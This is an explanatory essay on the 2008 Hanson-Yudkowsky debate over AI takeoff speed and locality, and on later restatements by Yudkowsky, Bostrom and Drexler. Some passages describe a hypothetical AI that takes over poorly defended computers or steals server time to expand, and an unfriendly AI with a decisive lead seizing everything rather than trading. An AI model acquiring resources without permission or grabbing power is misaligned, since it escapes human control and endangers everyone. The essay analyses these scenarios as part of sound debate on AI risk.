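# Why gradual views of AI progress were slow to gain acceptance after the 2008 takeoff debate

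## What did the two sides of the 2008 debate disagree about?

A "takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would last and who would hold the new power at the end. The answers affect how people should prepare. If a takeoff gives no warning, researchers have to solve the safety problems before it starts, with no weaker systems to practise on. If it passes through visible stages, they can test those systems as they appear, and governments have time to act.

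The best-known argument on the question took place in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson taught at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had helped start in 2000, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He studied "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals lead it to treat people well even once it is more powerful than they are. The two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there in posts and comments, mostly in November and December. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller wrote guest posts, both closer to Yudkowsky's side than to Hanson's.

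Thousands of blog readers followed the exchange. One of them, Scott Alexander, compares its standing among transhumanists, people who hope technology will remake the human condition, to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, 2022). The participants called a sudden takeoff "foom", and the word appears in the title of the book that collects the posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

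Yudkowsky started from the origin of life and worked forward, so his reasoning is spread across many posts. Hanson kept asking for the main argument, and at one point wrote out Yudkowsky's case himself so he could respond to it.

### Where they agreed and where they split

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact. In *Setting the Stage*, a post listing their common ground, Hanson wrote that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly on how it would arrive. Hanson expected brain emulations, software copies of particular human brains, to come first, while Yudkowsky thought directly programmed AI was more likely to.

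Hanson also expected growth to speed up greatly, based on earlier speed-ups such as those brought by farming and industry. He predicted that the change would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. World output now doubles about every 25 years. At one doubling a month, it would grow roughly four-thousandfold in a year. He put the chance that the historical pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

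Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

That description requires the change to be sudden, extreme and local. Extreme means that the AI gains a power nobody can resist, and local means that the change happens to one system while the rest of the world stays about the same. Hanson could imagine the leader in brain emulation earning trillions, or a leading nation dominating the world as Britain once had, but he couldn't see how that leader would get far enough ahead to take over the world.

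### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation power, the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. If the atoms of a car were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind. Making a car takes a process that can find the rare arrangements that work. Natural selection and human thought are both processes of this kind. He argued that the speed of the search depends on the resources behind it, how efficiently the process turns those resources into search, and how many good designs lie close to those already found.

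Yudkowsky argued that in Earth's history so far, the process that searches for new designs has hardly changed while its products have piled up. Natural selection produced butterflies and cats, but with rare exceptions, such as the invention of sex, its products did not change how natural selection works. People then produced science and technology using much the same brains as the first farmers. Progress still accelerated, because one discovery opens the way to others. An AI able to rewrite its own code would change the search process itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky credited the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea that this recursive self-improvement could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

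Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there, dy/dt = my, giving compound interest, y = e^(mt). In general, feeding a process's output back into its own growth replaces an equation of the form y = f(t) with one of the form dy/dt = f(y). He doubted that anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI, but used the contrast to argue that old growth curves are a poor guide once this feedback begins.

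A closed loop of self-improvement can also stop improving. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run one on itself. In Yudkowsky's example, the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more savings, so the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and stops at 25%. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb and even its rules for making rules, but it also stopped making progress. Yudkowsky's example of a loop that keeps growing was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each fission caused 1.0006 more on average, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

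Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve very rapidly. He thought it improbable that the returns to self-improvement would diminish at exactly the rate needed for it to advance at a pace people could follow. He also had some evidence that the returns to better brain design do not fall off sharply, at least up to the human level. The evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

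The mathematics supports a weaker claim. A reader commented under the post that m in dy/dt = my can take any value, so the equation contains no boundary between fast and slow, which seems right. Suppose instead that growth follows dy/dt = y^a. If a is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. If a equals 1, growth is steadily exponential. If a is above 1, y reaches infinity in finite time. Only the last case is an explosion in the strict sense, and Yudkowsky said he was not predicting literal infinities. So his "keyhole" has to mean the range of speeds that humans would find manageable. He said roughly this in reply to another reader, comparing human timescales to livable temperatures, which are rare in a universe that is mostly far hotter or far colder.

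The comparison works only if nothing ties an AI's progress to human speeds. The same reader objected that humans would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and that even afterwards it would depend on the human economy for its parts. Yudkowsky had an answer for a later stage, when the AI does its own research, but under this objection there could still be years of visible progress before that.

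Yudkowsky had another reason to expect a jump, which did not depend on self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago, yet only humans have science and industry. Perhaps general intelligence has a threshold, where a few final changes make a limited mind vastly more capable. Yudkowsky said that the evidence only "lightly suggests" this. A few million years is enough time for a long cascade of changes, each making the next more likely, and an AI written by programmers need not develop the way brains evolved. Hanson attributed the human lead to the barrier between species, which kept useful genes from spreading to chimpanzees. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the comparison on other grounds a decade later.

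Deep insights were a further source of jumps. By an insight Yudkowsky meant a piece of knowledge that cuts the cost of solving a whole range of problems, as calculus did in physics. Programmers with such an insight into intelligence could pull well ahead of rivals who lacked it. He expected the sharpest break at the point where an AI could do AI theory itself, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject as well as its own code. (Hanson's view was that a few insights have very wide scope and a great many have narrow scope.)

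Gaining hardware might make the jump larger. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. If it then took over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rented many more, every later improvement would run on the larger base. He suggested that an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

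### Why one project might outrun the world

A burst of progress would not by itself put a single project ahead of everyone else combined. If improvements spread quickly, the burst would improve many AIs at once and benefit the firms that own them. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade improvements to their minds. Researchers in 2008 built their systems on incompatible designs. Someone writing a new AI program could sometimes get data from elsewhere, but would not buy what another program had already learned. Even two AIs running identical code would need a common language to share what they knew if each had formed its own concept of an apple.

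An AI that improves its own code avoids that friction. Its gains would mostly stay inside it, and if they compounded fast enough, a modest head start would become an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky added that even if AIs learned to trade improvements, humans would be left out, since nobody can install a better algorithm in a living brain.

This part of Yudkowsky's case depended heavily on the state of the field at the time. He accepted that things might change, but left it to anyone who expected sharing to show why it would happen.

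Shulman reached a similar conclusion starting from brain emulation, the technology Hanson preferred. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage, only its supply of computers limits the size of its research staff. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he modeled the rate of research on emulation design as the amount of hardware available times the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. That number rises as the research accumulates. This is the same loop as Yudkowsky's, with copied people in place of self-rewriting code, and Shulman also thought that steady doubling would require a very particular relation between the quantities. The first government to develop emulations could devote much of its nation's computing to the research. Miller added that the American and Chinese militaries might each take safety risks for fear of losing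 the race. Hanson replied that both writers assumed people would act as though they were already in a total war.

### Smooth, slow and shared progress

Suddenness, speed and locality are easy to confuse, and an invented example from Alexander helps to separate them. In it, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, reaching about 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. The growth never jumps above its trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Yet during the seventh year the AI goes from well below the average person to above nearly everyone, and an observer with only a vague measure of its ability might have noticed little before then.

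Progress like this is continuous and very fast. If the tripling took thirty years instead of one, progress would still be continuous, but slow. A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend, and its size can be measured by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Decades of stagnation could follow even a large discontinuity. The curve of continuous progress could look the same whether one laboratory owned all the AI systems or ten thousand firms sold each other improvements throughout.

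Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that was fast, probably discontinuous, and local. Hanson disagreed with only part of this, though people often remember him as disagreeing with all of it. Alexander describes Hanson as expecting change over decades or centuries, and Yudkowsky as expecting it over a few hours to a few years. That description of Hanson broadly fits his comparison with the Industrial Revolution but not his numbers, which included an economy that doubles every month, a fast pace of change. Hanson also wrote that earlier growth modes had appeared "with little warning".

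In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician Olle Häggström thought the deeper difference was in method. Hanson liked to extend past trends, which is close to what forecasters call the outside view. Yudkowsky predicted things that had never happened by reasoning about how mechanisms combine, which is the inside view. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall and thought Hanson's handful of growth transitions was too small a data set. But he was not sure Yudkowsky had met Hanson's challenge to explain why earlier tools for improving tools had not set off an explosion.

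Hanson kept returning to locality. In the comments under *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky's post on chimpanzees and humans, he asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to others, and why an unfriendly AI would use them for war rather than trade. He called this the key point and said he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it clearly.

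## What was Hanson's case for gradual progress driven by trade?

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary business plan in *Fund UberTool?*, one of the posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, using each better version to build the next. Apart from a few minor patents, it will keep its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to say what would persuade them that the plan had even a tiny chance.

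Hanson agreed that tools improve tools. But he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at designing better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

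Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool requires a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team with an AI to take over the world if nobody should have expected it of Engelbart's team.

Yudkowsky answered in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* with two hypothetical calculations. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The true gain is 2%, because the hard part of writing is thinking, which the software doesn't help with. Suppose also that a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. A tool that makes its members 50% more productive then speeds up its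 overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had kept everything secret. He thought an AI could succeed because it could take over the research itself, so that most of the cycle of improvement would happen inside one project.

The two men therefore gave similar accounts of Engelbart but disagreed about how much of the work an AI could bring in-house before its rivals did the same. Yudkowsky's arithmetic gives some support to Hanson's view. If an AI did half of a project's research instantly and the other half continued at the old speed, the research as a whole would go only twice as fast.

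Hanson returned to investors in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, his answer to the claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. He imagined a start-up that has studied many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much slower or much faster than the interest rate, so the founders argue that even a 0.1% chance of the fast case justifies the investment. An investor would laugh, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no general law forbids such growth, and that he expected the vast majority of AIs to go nowhere. His reply answers the claim that an explosion is impossible, but Hanson was arguing about how often to expect one.

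### What the growth eras predict

Hanson looked at how the world economy had sped up before, instead of modelling an AI's insides. His article *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum (2008), used estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. For most of the past 7,000 years, output doubled about every 900 years. With industry, the doubling time fell to about 15 years, 60 times as fast. The change from foraging to farming sped up growth even more, by a factor of about 250 according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, which summarises Hanson's analysis. That implies a doubling time for foragers of roughly 225,000 years.

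| Era | Began (years ago) | Doubling time of output | Doublings, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million | 225,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 10,000 | 900 years | 11 |
| Industry | 200 | 15 years | 13 |

The last column divides the length of each era by its doubling time. This overstates the number of doublings for industry, which took a long time to reach its full speed. Still, each earlier era gave way to a faster one after about ten doublings, so Hanson thought another change was perhaps overdue.

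Hanson estimated the next doubling time by assuming that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks. He had also argued in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) that industry was still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years, which divided by 250 gives about nine days. He therefore forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. This range depends heavily on the size of the jump, since dividing fifteen years by 60 gives three months.

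Hanson called the past acceleration "quite discontinuous" and expected further sudden jumps in the growth rate, but he expected power to shift gradually between groups. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, whereas farming and industry spread to many peoples who had not invented them. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked far more easily by the time of farming and industry. He expected the next jump to be worldwide too, unless AI projects faced barriers to sharing as high as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

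Yudkowsky distrusted old growth curves. He gave the example of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on human engineers. He would expect chips to improve faster if minds running a million times faster did the engineering. He also complained that Hanson seemed to predict the same one-month doubling whether the next big invention was a self-improving superintelligence or a series of pills worth five IQ points each. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over the possible next inventions, and that he was unsure what rate would go with each.

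Hanson then used the same history to test Yudkowsky's theory that changes to the process of finding new designs matter most. If the theory were right, the greatest accelerations should have followed the arrival of human culture, with smaller ones after writing and science. Hanson instead found three accelerations of similar size, at the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that it hadn't occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation, and that he was talking about how fast new designs appear, which need not affect population or output. That may be right, but it made his theory very hard to check. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next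 change in how designs are found to cause a speed-up when past changes had no clear link to past speed-ups.

Hanson also had trouble meeting his own standard. In *Test Near, Apply Far* he argued that people should test new theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, and that economists had spent decades vetting theirs. Yudkowsky asked which vetted theory would show what would have happened to Moore's Law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970 onwards. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written in 1998, which treated Moore's Law as externally determined and left out minds that think faster than people. He called the model an early and crude attempt, so economists had no well-tested answer to Yudkowsky's question either.

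### Many small innovations

Hanson used "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. He cared about it because it affects how far one team can get ahead by keeping innovations secret. In a hypothetical case where an AI's ability is the sum of 1,000 equal innovations, a team that keeps 20 of them secret has all 1,000 while its rivals have 980, so it leads by about 2%. If a single secret innovation instead supplies half of all ability, the team that has it is twice as capable as any rival.

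In 2008 Hanson mostly asserted that innovation looks like the first case, based on Engelbart's story and what he knew of research on economic growth. He explained the intuition best two years later, in *Is the City-ularity Near?*. Land in and around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how the city brings people together. Yet nobody worries that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities, design a far better one and use the profits to conquer the world, Hanson wrote, because cities work well by getting a great many details right. He thought the same was true of minds.

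His statistical evidence came later still, in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias about how often papers are cited. A review in *Science* had reported that most fields fall on the same curve when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. A few papers get a great many citations, but they account for a fairly small share of the total. Hanson reasoned that if AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be too. He did not have separate figures for recent machine learning, and offered the comparison as a test that could change his mind.

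The uniformity of the curve weakens this evidence. If citations look alike in every field, they may not distinguish fields that have had great breakthroughs from fields that haven't. Hanson acknowledged that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field, whatever the size of the advance, though he thought this unlikely. A reader on Overcoming Bias added that companies and armies have reasons to keep their most important research secret, in which case it leaves no citations. Another gave the example of the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield, but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

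The bomb is the more serious difficulty, because it is consistent with Hanson's premise. Progress can consist entirely of small steps and still produce a jump in what a machine can do, if the machine doesn't work until nearly all of the steps are in place.

Hanson's other example was a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. He described it from memory in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a research group that studies the future of AI, and gave no figures. He said the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total, though the line was not perfectly smooth. The example fits his general picture of technology, but it tracks improvements to a machine that already worked, so it can't show whether general intelligence has a threshold.

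Hanson accepted that large lumps happen, and he listed nuclear weapons and the origin of humans among them. When Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, as a new example, Hanson compared it to a big earthquake. He argued that one such event should barely change anyone's estimate of how often they occur, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

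### Knowledge against architecture

If minds are like cities, most of an AI's ability should come from how much it knows, and its overall design, or "architecture", should matter less. Hanson relied mainly on the views of Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. His next project, Cyc, employed people to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described content as the bottleneck to AI and everything else as scaffolding. Hanson thought that anyone who ranked Eurisko so highly should take its maker's conclusion seriously. He added in *I Heart Cyc* that if architecture was overrated, an intelligence explosion driven by better architecture was less plausible.

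Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He suggested replacing every English word in an AI with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc would be left with some counting and a little logic. He also argued that training a chimpanzee to hold up the right signs would not teach it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that the same replacement would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. He added that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not learn, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not turn out to be a good first step.

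Hanson could have been right that an intelligent system needs a great deal of knowledge, even if he was wrong about Cyc. That need would slow a takeoff only if people had to supply the knowledge slowly and by hand. Lenat planned to enter knowledge by hand until the system could read and learn for itself. After that, it might take in libraries very quickly, which sounds more like Yudkowsky's story than Hanson's.

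Hanson returned to architecture in *The Age of Em* (2016), in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). The passage lists fifteen objections to a local explosion in one paragraph. It argues, for example, that architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which needs little difference in the brain. The point about culture is the most useful, because it explains how a small change in brains could have had enormous effects without implying that a small change in code would do the same. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited were much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser, who had earlier run Yudkowsky's institute, agreed.

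### When a lead leaks away

A team can gain a large lead even if each innovation is small. In the example with 1,000 innovations, a team that kept 500 of them secret would also be twice as capable as its rivals. Hanson therefore had to explain why secrets get out and why teams depend on each other.

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead. The lead grows when rivals start with unequal resources, when early wins make later ones more likely, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms can see what the others are doing, share standards that make copying easy, own shares in each other, or buy parts from one another, since the winner's success then enriches its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

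Hanson suspected that people underrate the importance of trade. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he argued that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that made most of what they used. For example, they picture independent colonies in space, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and few people want to build those. He saw the idea of a lone AI outgrowing the world as another example. Such an AI would have to make great progress using only its own advances, while everyone else drew on advances from everywhere.

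Trade restrains a project only while the project needs its trading partners. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a software company must buy chips and electricity and can't improve what it buys. A factory that could build anything from raw atoms, including more factories, would not have that limit. He conceded that such machines might arrive gradually in many countries at once, without giving anyone a sudden advantage. Hanson replied that even complete automation wouldn't necessarily lead to self-sufficiency, since each group could automate one part of production and ship the results to the others.

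Sharing can also fail because it is too slow. Yudkowsky described emulated researchers who think ten thousand times faster than people, so a lead of fifty minutes would give them almost a year of extra thinking time. Hanson's own forecasts raise the same problem. Suppose one team is a month ahead of its rivals and its capability grows at the same rate as the economy. The team would be about 0.2% more capable than its rivals if the economy doubles every 25 years, twice as capable if it doubles every month, and about twenty times as capable if it doubles every week. For Hanson's conclusion to hold during the transition he predicted, secrets would have to leak much faster than they do now. He more or less recognised this in *Stuck In Throat*, where he said that what he found hardest to believe in Yudkowsky's account was growth so fast that it outran the usual lead of one team over another and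 the time others need to react.

Finally, the leader may not want to share. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is indifferent to human welfare and has just gained a decisive lead. It would get 10 units of whatever it values by trading and 1,000 by taking everything. Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but he worried that expecting such a war brings it about, because a group that believes its rivals will never share stops sharing too. He therefore wanted people to stop describing new technologies as total wars without a strong reason.

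Yudkowsky replied that expectations make the difference only under some conditions. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can dominate even when everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, one party will pull ahead unless everyone shares. If it has cliffs, sharing everything up to the last day doesn't help, because whoever makes the next discovery can take over. He thought progress in nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep and that progress in AI had cliffs. Hanson was not persuaded that AI differed so much from every earlier technology.

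### The premises that carry the conclusion

Hanson's conclusion that no single project would take over depends on two of these claims: that no secret innovation supplies a large share of an AI's ability, and that innovations spread quickly compared with the speed of growth. UberTool and Engelbart illustrate both. The claim about content is one reason to believe that innovations are small. The growth eras matter much less to his conclusion than their prominence suggests. They bear mainly on when the next speed-up comes and how fast it is, so one could reject the whole series and still expect power to remain spread out.

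Given what people knew in 2008, the claim about small innovations was the better supported. It described most technology well, and Yudkowsky's main counterexample, the human brain, came from evolution, not engineering. But the claim was about what usually happens, and nobody knew what was still needed to build general intelligence. The claim's good record across ordinary technologies makes a local explosion unlikely, but it doesn't obviously justify putting the chance below 1%, as Hanson did.

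Hanson's case for the importance of content was weakest where it relied on Cyc. The project had been running since 1984, and Hanson himself thought it had captured so little common sense that it gave "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI arriving soon. His claim about trade also had little support from AI itself. Yudkowsky could point out that AI programs of the time hardly ever used what other programs had learned, while Hanson's examples came from firms and nations. Hanson could have made more of the fact that a project can lose its lead without any trade in finished parts, because AI researchers published papers, moved between jobs and copied each other's methods. Even Yudkowsky allowed that general insights would pass between projects more easily than learned knowledge would.

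### The 2019 restatement

In February 2019 Hanson returned to the subject in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He began with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who expected capitalism to leave each industry under one monopolist and then to merge the monopolists into a few giants. He compared this with the fear that one AI would end up running everything. The post was prompted by a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, such as translating, planning or testing software, often from different firms. Even training a system to do a new task would be a service.

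Hanson noticed that Drexler was writing about a different kind of lump. Hanson's argument was about innovations and whether one discovery could put a team far ahead, while Drexler's was about tasks and whether one system has to do many of them together. Either kind of lump can occur without the other. For example, a laboratory might combine thousands of small, published improvements into one system that does everything, and ten competing laboratories might each own such a system.

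Drexler's critics doubted that the services would stay separate. The blogger Peter McCluskey thought a cure for cancer might take hours or months longer if people had to divide the work into narrow pieces and check each one than if they used a single agent. He found it unsettling that this delay might tempt someone to use the agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that separate services would probably come first. But he expected a unified agent to overtake them at most tasks, as had happened in machine vision and language, where systems that learned a whole task at once overtook those that engineers had assembled from parts.

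Hanson answered with the economics of firm size. Firms tend to do work themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when a contract to outsource it would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to grow without limit. He suggested that anyone afraid of giant AI firms should start with the policies that favour size, such as taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not to the same exchanges within one.

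The comparison holds only as far as software resembles companies. Coordinating people in a large firm takes a lot of effort, whereas two tasks inside one AI might draw on the same learned abilities with no extra effort. Another of Drexler's critics made much the same point. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need a lot more.

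## How do we know the arguments made little headway?

The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same question about takeoff in 2008 and again several years later, but nobody seems to have done this. The available evidence is mostly what people published and polls about when human-level AI would arrive, rather than how fast progress would be afterwards. The closest thing to a direct test is a vote held in 2011.

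### The vote at Jane Street

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The motion was well chosen because it concerned locality, the point on which Hanson had pressed him hardest in 2008. Before the debate, 45 people voted for Yudkowsky's side and 40 for Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 voted for Yudkowsky's side and 33 for Hanson's.

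Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, rightly put "won" in quotation marks. The number of votes fell from 85 to 65, and a reader who listened to the recording reported that the missing 20 voters had become undecided. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost seven, so it may be that nobody changed sides. Hanson's share of the votes cast rose from 47% to 51%, but one person voting the other way at the end would have reversed the result.

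Hanson said that the outcome probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually gain in such debates. In his earlier debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's vote rose from 10 to 20 while Caplan's fell from 42 to 25. Hanson's vote shrank in the debate with Yudkowsky.

The audience were also guests of a trading firm rather than people who worked on AI risk, whose views matter most here. Nearly half of the audience favoured Hanson's side before either man spoke. They had about ninety minutes to take in an argument that, by one reader's account, took at least twenty hours to read in its original form.

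That reader was writing on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009. Opinion on the debate was mixed there. One commenter found Hanson "hugely more effective" than Yudkowsky. Another remembered Hanson's case in 2008 as so weak that Yudkowsky had hardly needed to answer it. A third pointed out that Hanson's arguments about small teams did not cover governments, which start with a large share of the world's researchers and are better at keeping secrets. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and the commenter thought a four-year lead in human-level AI would be very long. Somebody suggested polling the site about it.

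### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's institute made Hanson's objections available to its supporters. In 2013 it gave away the whole exchange as a 730-page e-book, with a transcript of the Jane Street debate. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, had also asked the writer Kaj Sotala for a summary, which fills 56 pages. Häggström thought the summary competent and fair but couldn't see why the book needed it. The book ends with a new technical report by Yudkowsky, which takes up about 150 pages according to the contents list, compared with 12 for Hanson's two closing posts.

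*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the case for a fast takeoff as a question about returns on investment. If an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking does it get back for the thinking it put in? Yudkowsky called this the return on "cognitive reinvestment". He returned to his 2008 example of the first nuclear reactor and compared the return to the reactor's k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces.

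If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Yudkowsky's example is a world where results grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets about 6.908 back. If it adds that to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. People in such a world could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth building.

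If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady, as it has been in the world economy for many decades. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. No single AI, even one at human level, contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. Growth speeds up gradually as AIs become cheaper and do more of the thinking in the economy.

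If k is far above 1, the result can be an explosion, but only if the returns also come quickly. The reactor took two minutes to double its output because it depended on the 0.6% of its neutrons that arrived late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them, k was 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough alone to give a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, the slow returns are those that have to wait for a new chip factory. An AI that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's servers, gets its returns almost immediately.

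As in 2008, Yudkowsky expected high returns because an AI could improve its own mind, which people had never been able to do. But his new framing is clearer, and in it he takes Hanson's position more seriously. It also weakens his earlier claim that self-improvement would need an improbable balance to proceed at a pace people could follow, since by his own account the world economy has kept roughly that balance for decades. He could answer that the brains doing the work stayed the same throughout. The value of k doesn't determine whether takeoff would be local, since k can describe one AI or a worldwide population of them, and Yudkowsky discussed that question separately.

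Yudkowsky presented the whole subject as an open problem. He wanted each side to write down the returns it expected and say which of its assumptions historical evidence could refute. So Hanson's objections had some effect on how he framed the problem, but five years after the debate they had not changed what he expected to happen.

### Speed in *Superintelligence*

The most influential book on AI risk in these years was *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from a LessWrong reading group, gives his definitions: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Hanson expected the transition to take a few years at most, so it would count as moderate. Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be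 excluded", but wanted readers to take the two faster kinds seriously.

In Bostrom's model, an AI's rate of improvement is "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. At a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI itself starts to supply most of the effort. If that effort then grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as the AI gets smarter, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

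Bostrom gave several reasons why improving an AI might be easy around the human level. There could be plenty of spare hardware for it to expand onto, and a human-level AI that read very fast could learn a lot from the internet in a short time. One key insight might also arrive only after everything else was in place.

Some members of the reading group were unconvinced, and one commenter under *Superintelligence 6* called the case for faster over slower takeoffs "weak". A commenter asked why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. (Large language models later did read much of the internet while they were still far below human level at most things.) The commenter made the same point about hardware, which developers would presumably have been using all along if it was cheap and helpful. Another reader answered that an AI might not be able to use these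 resources until it crossed some threshold, but admitted that the threshold would then need explaining.

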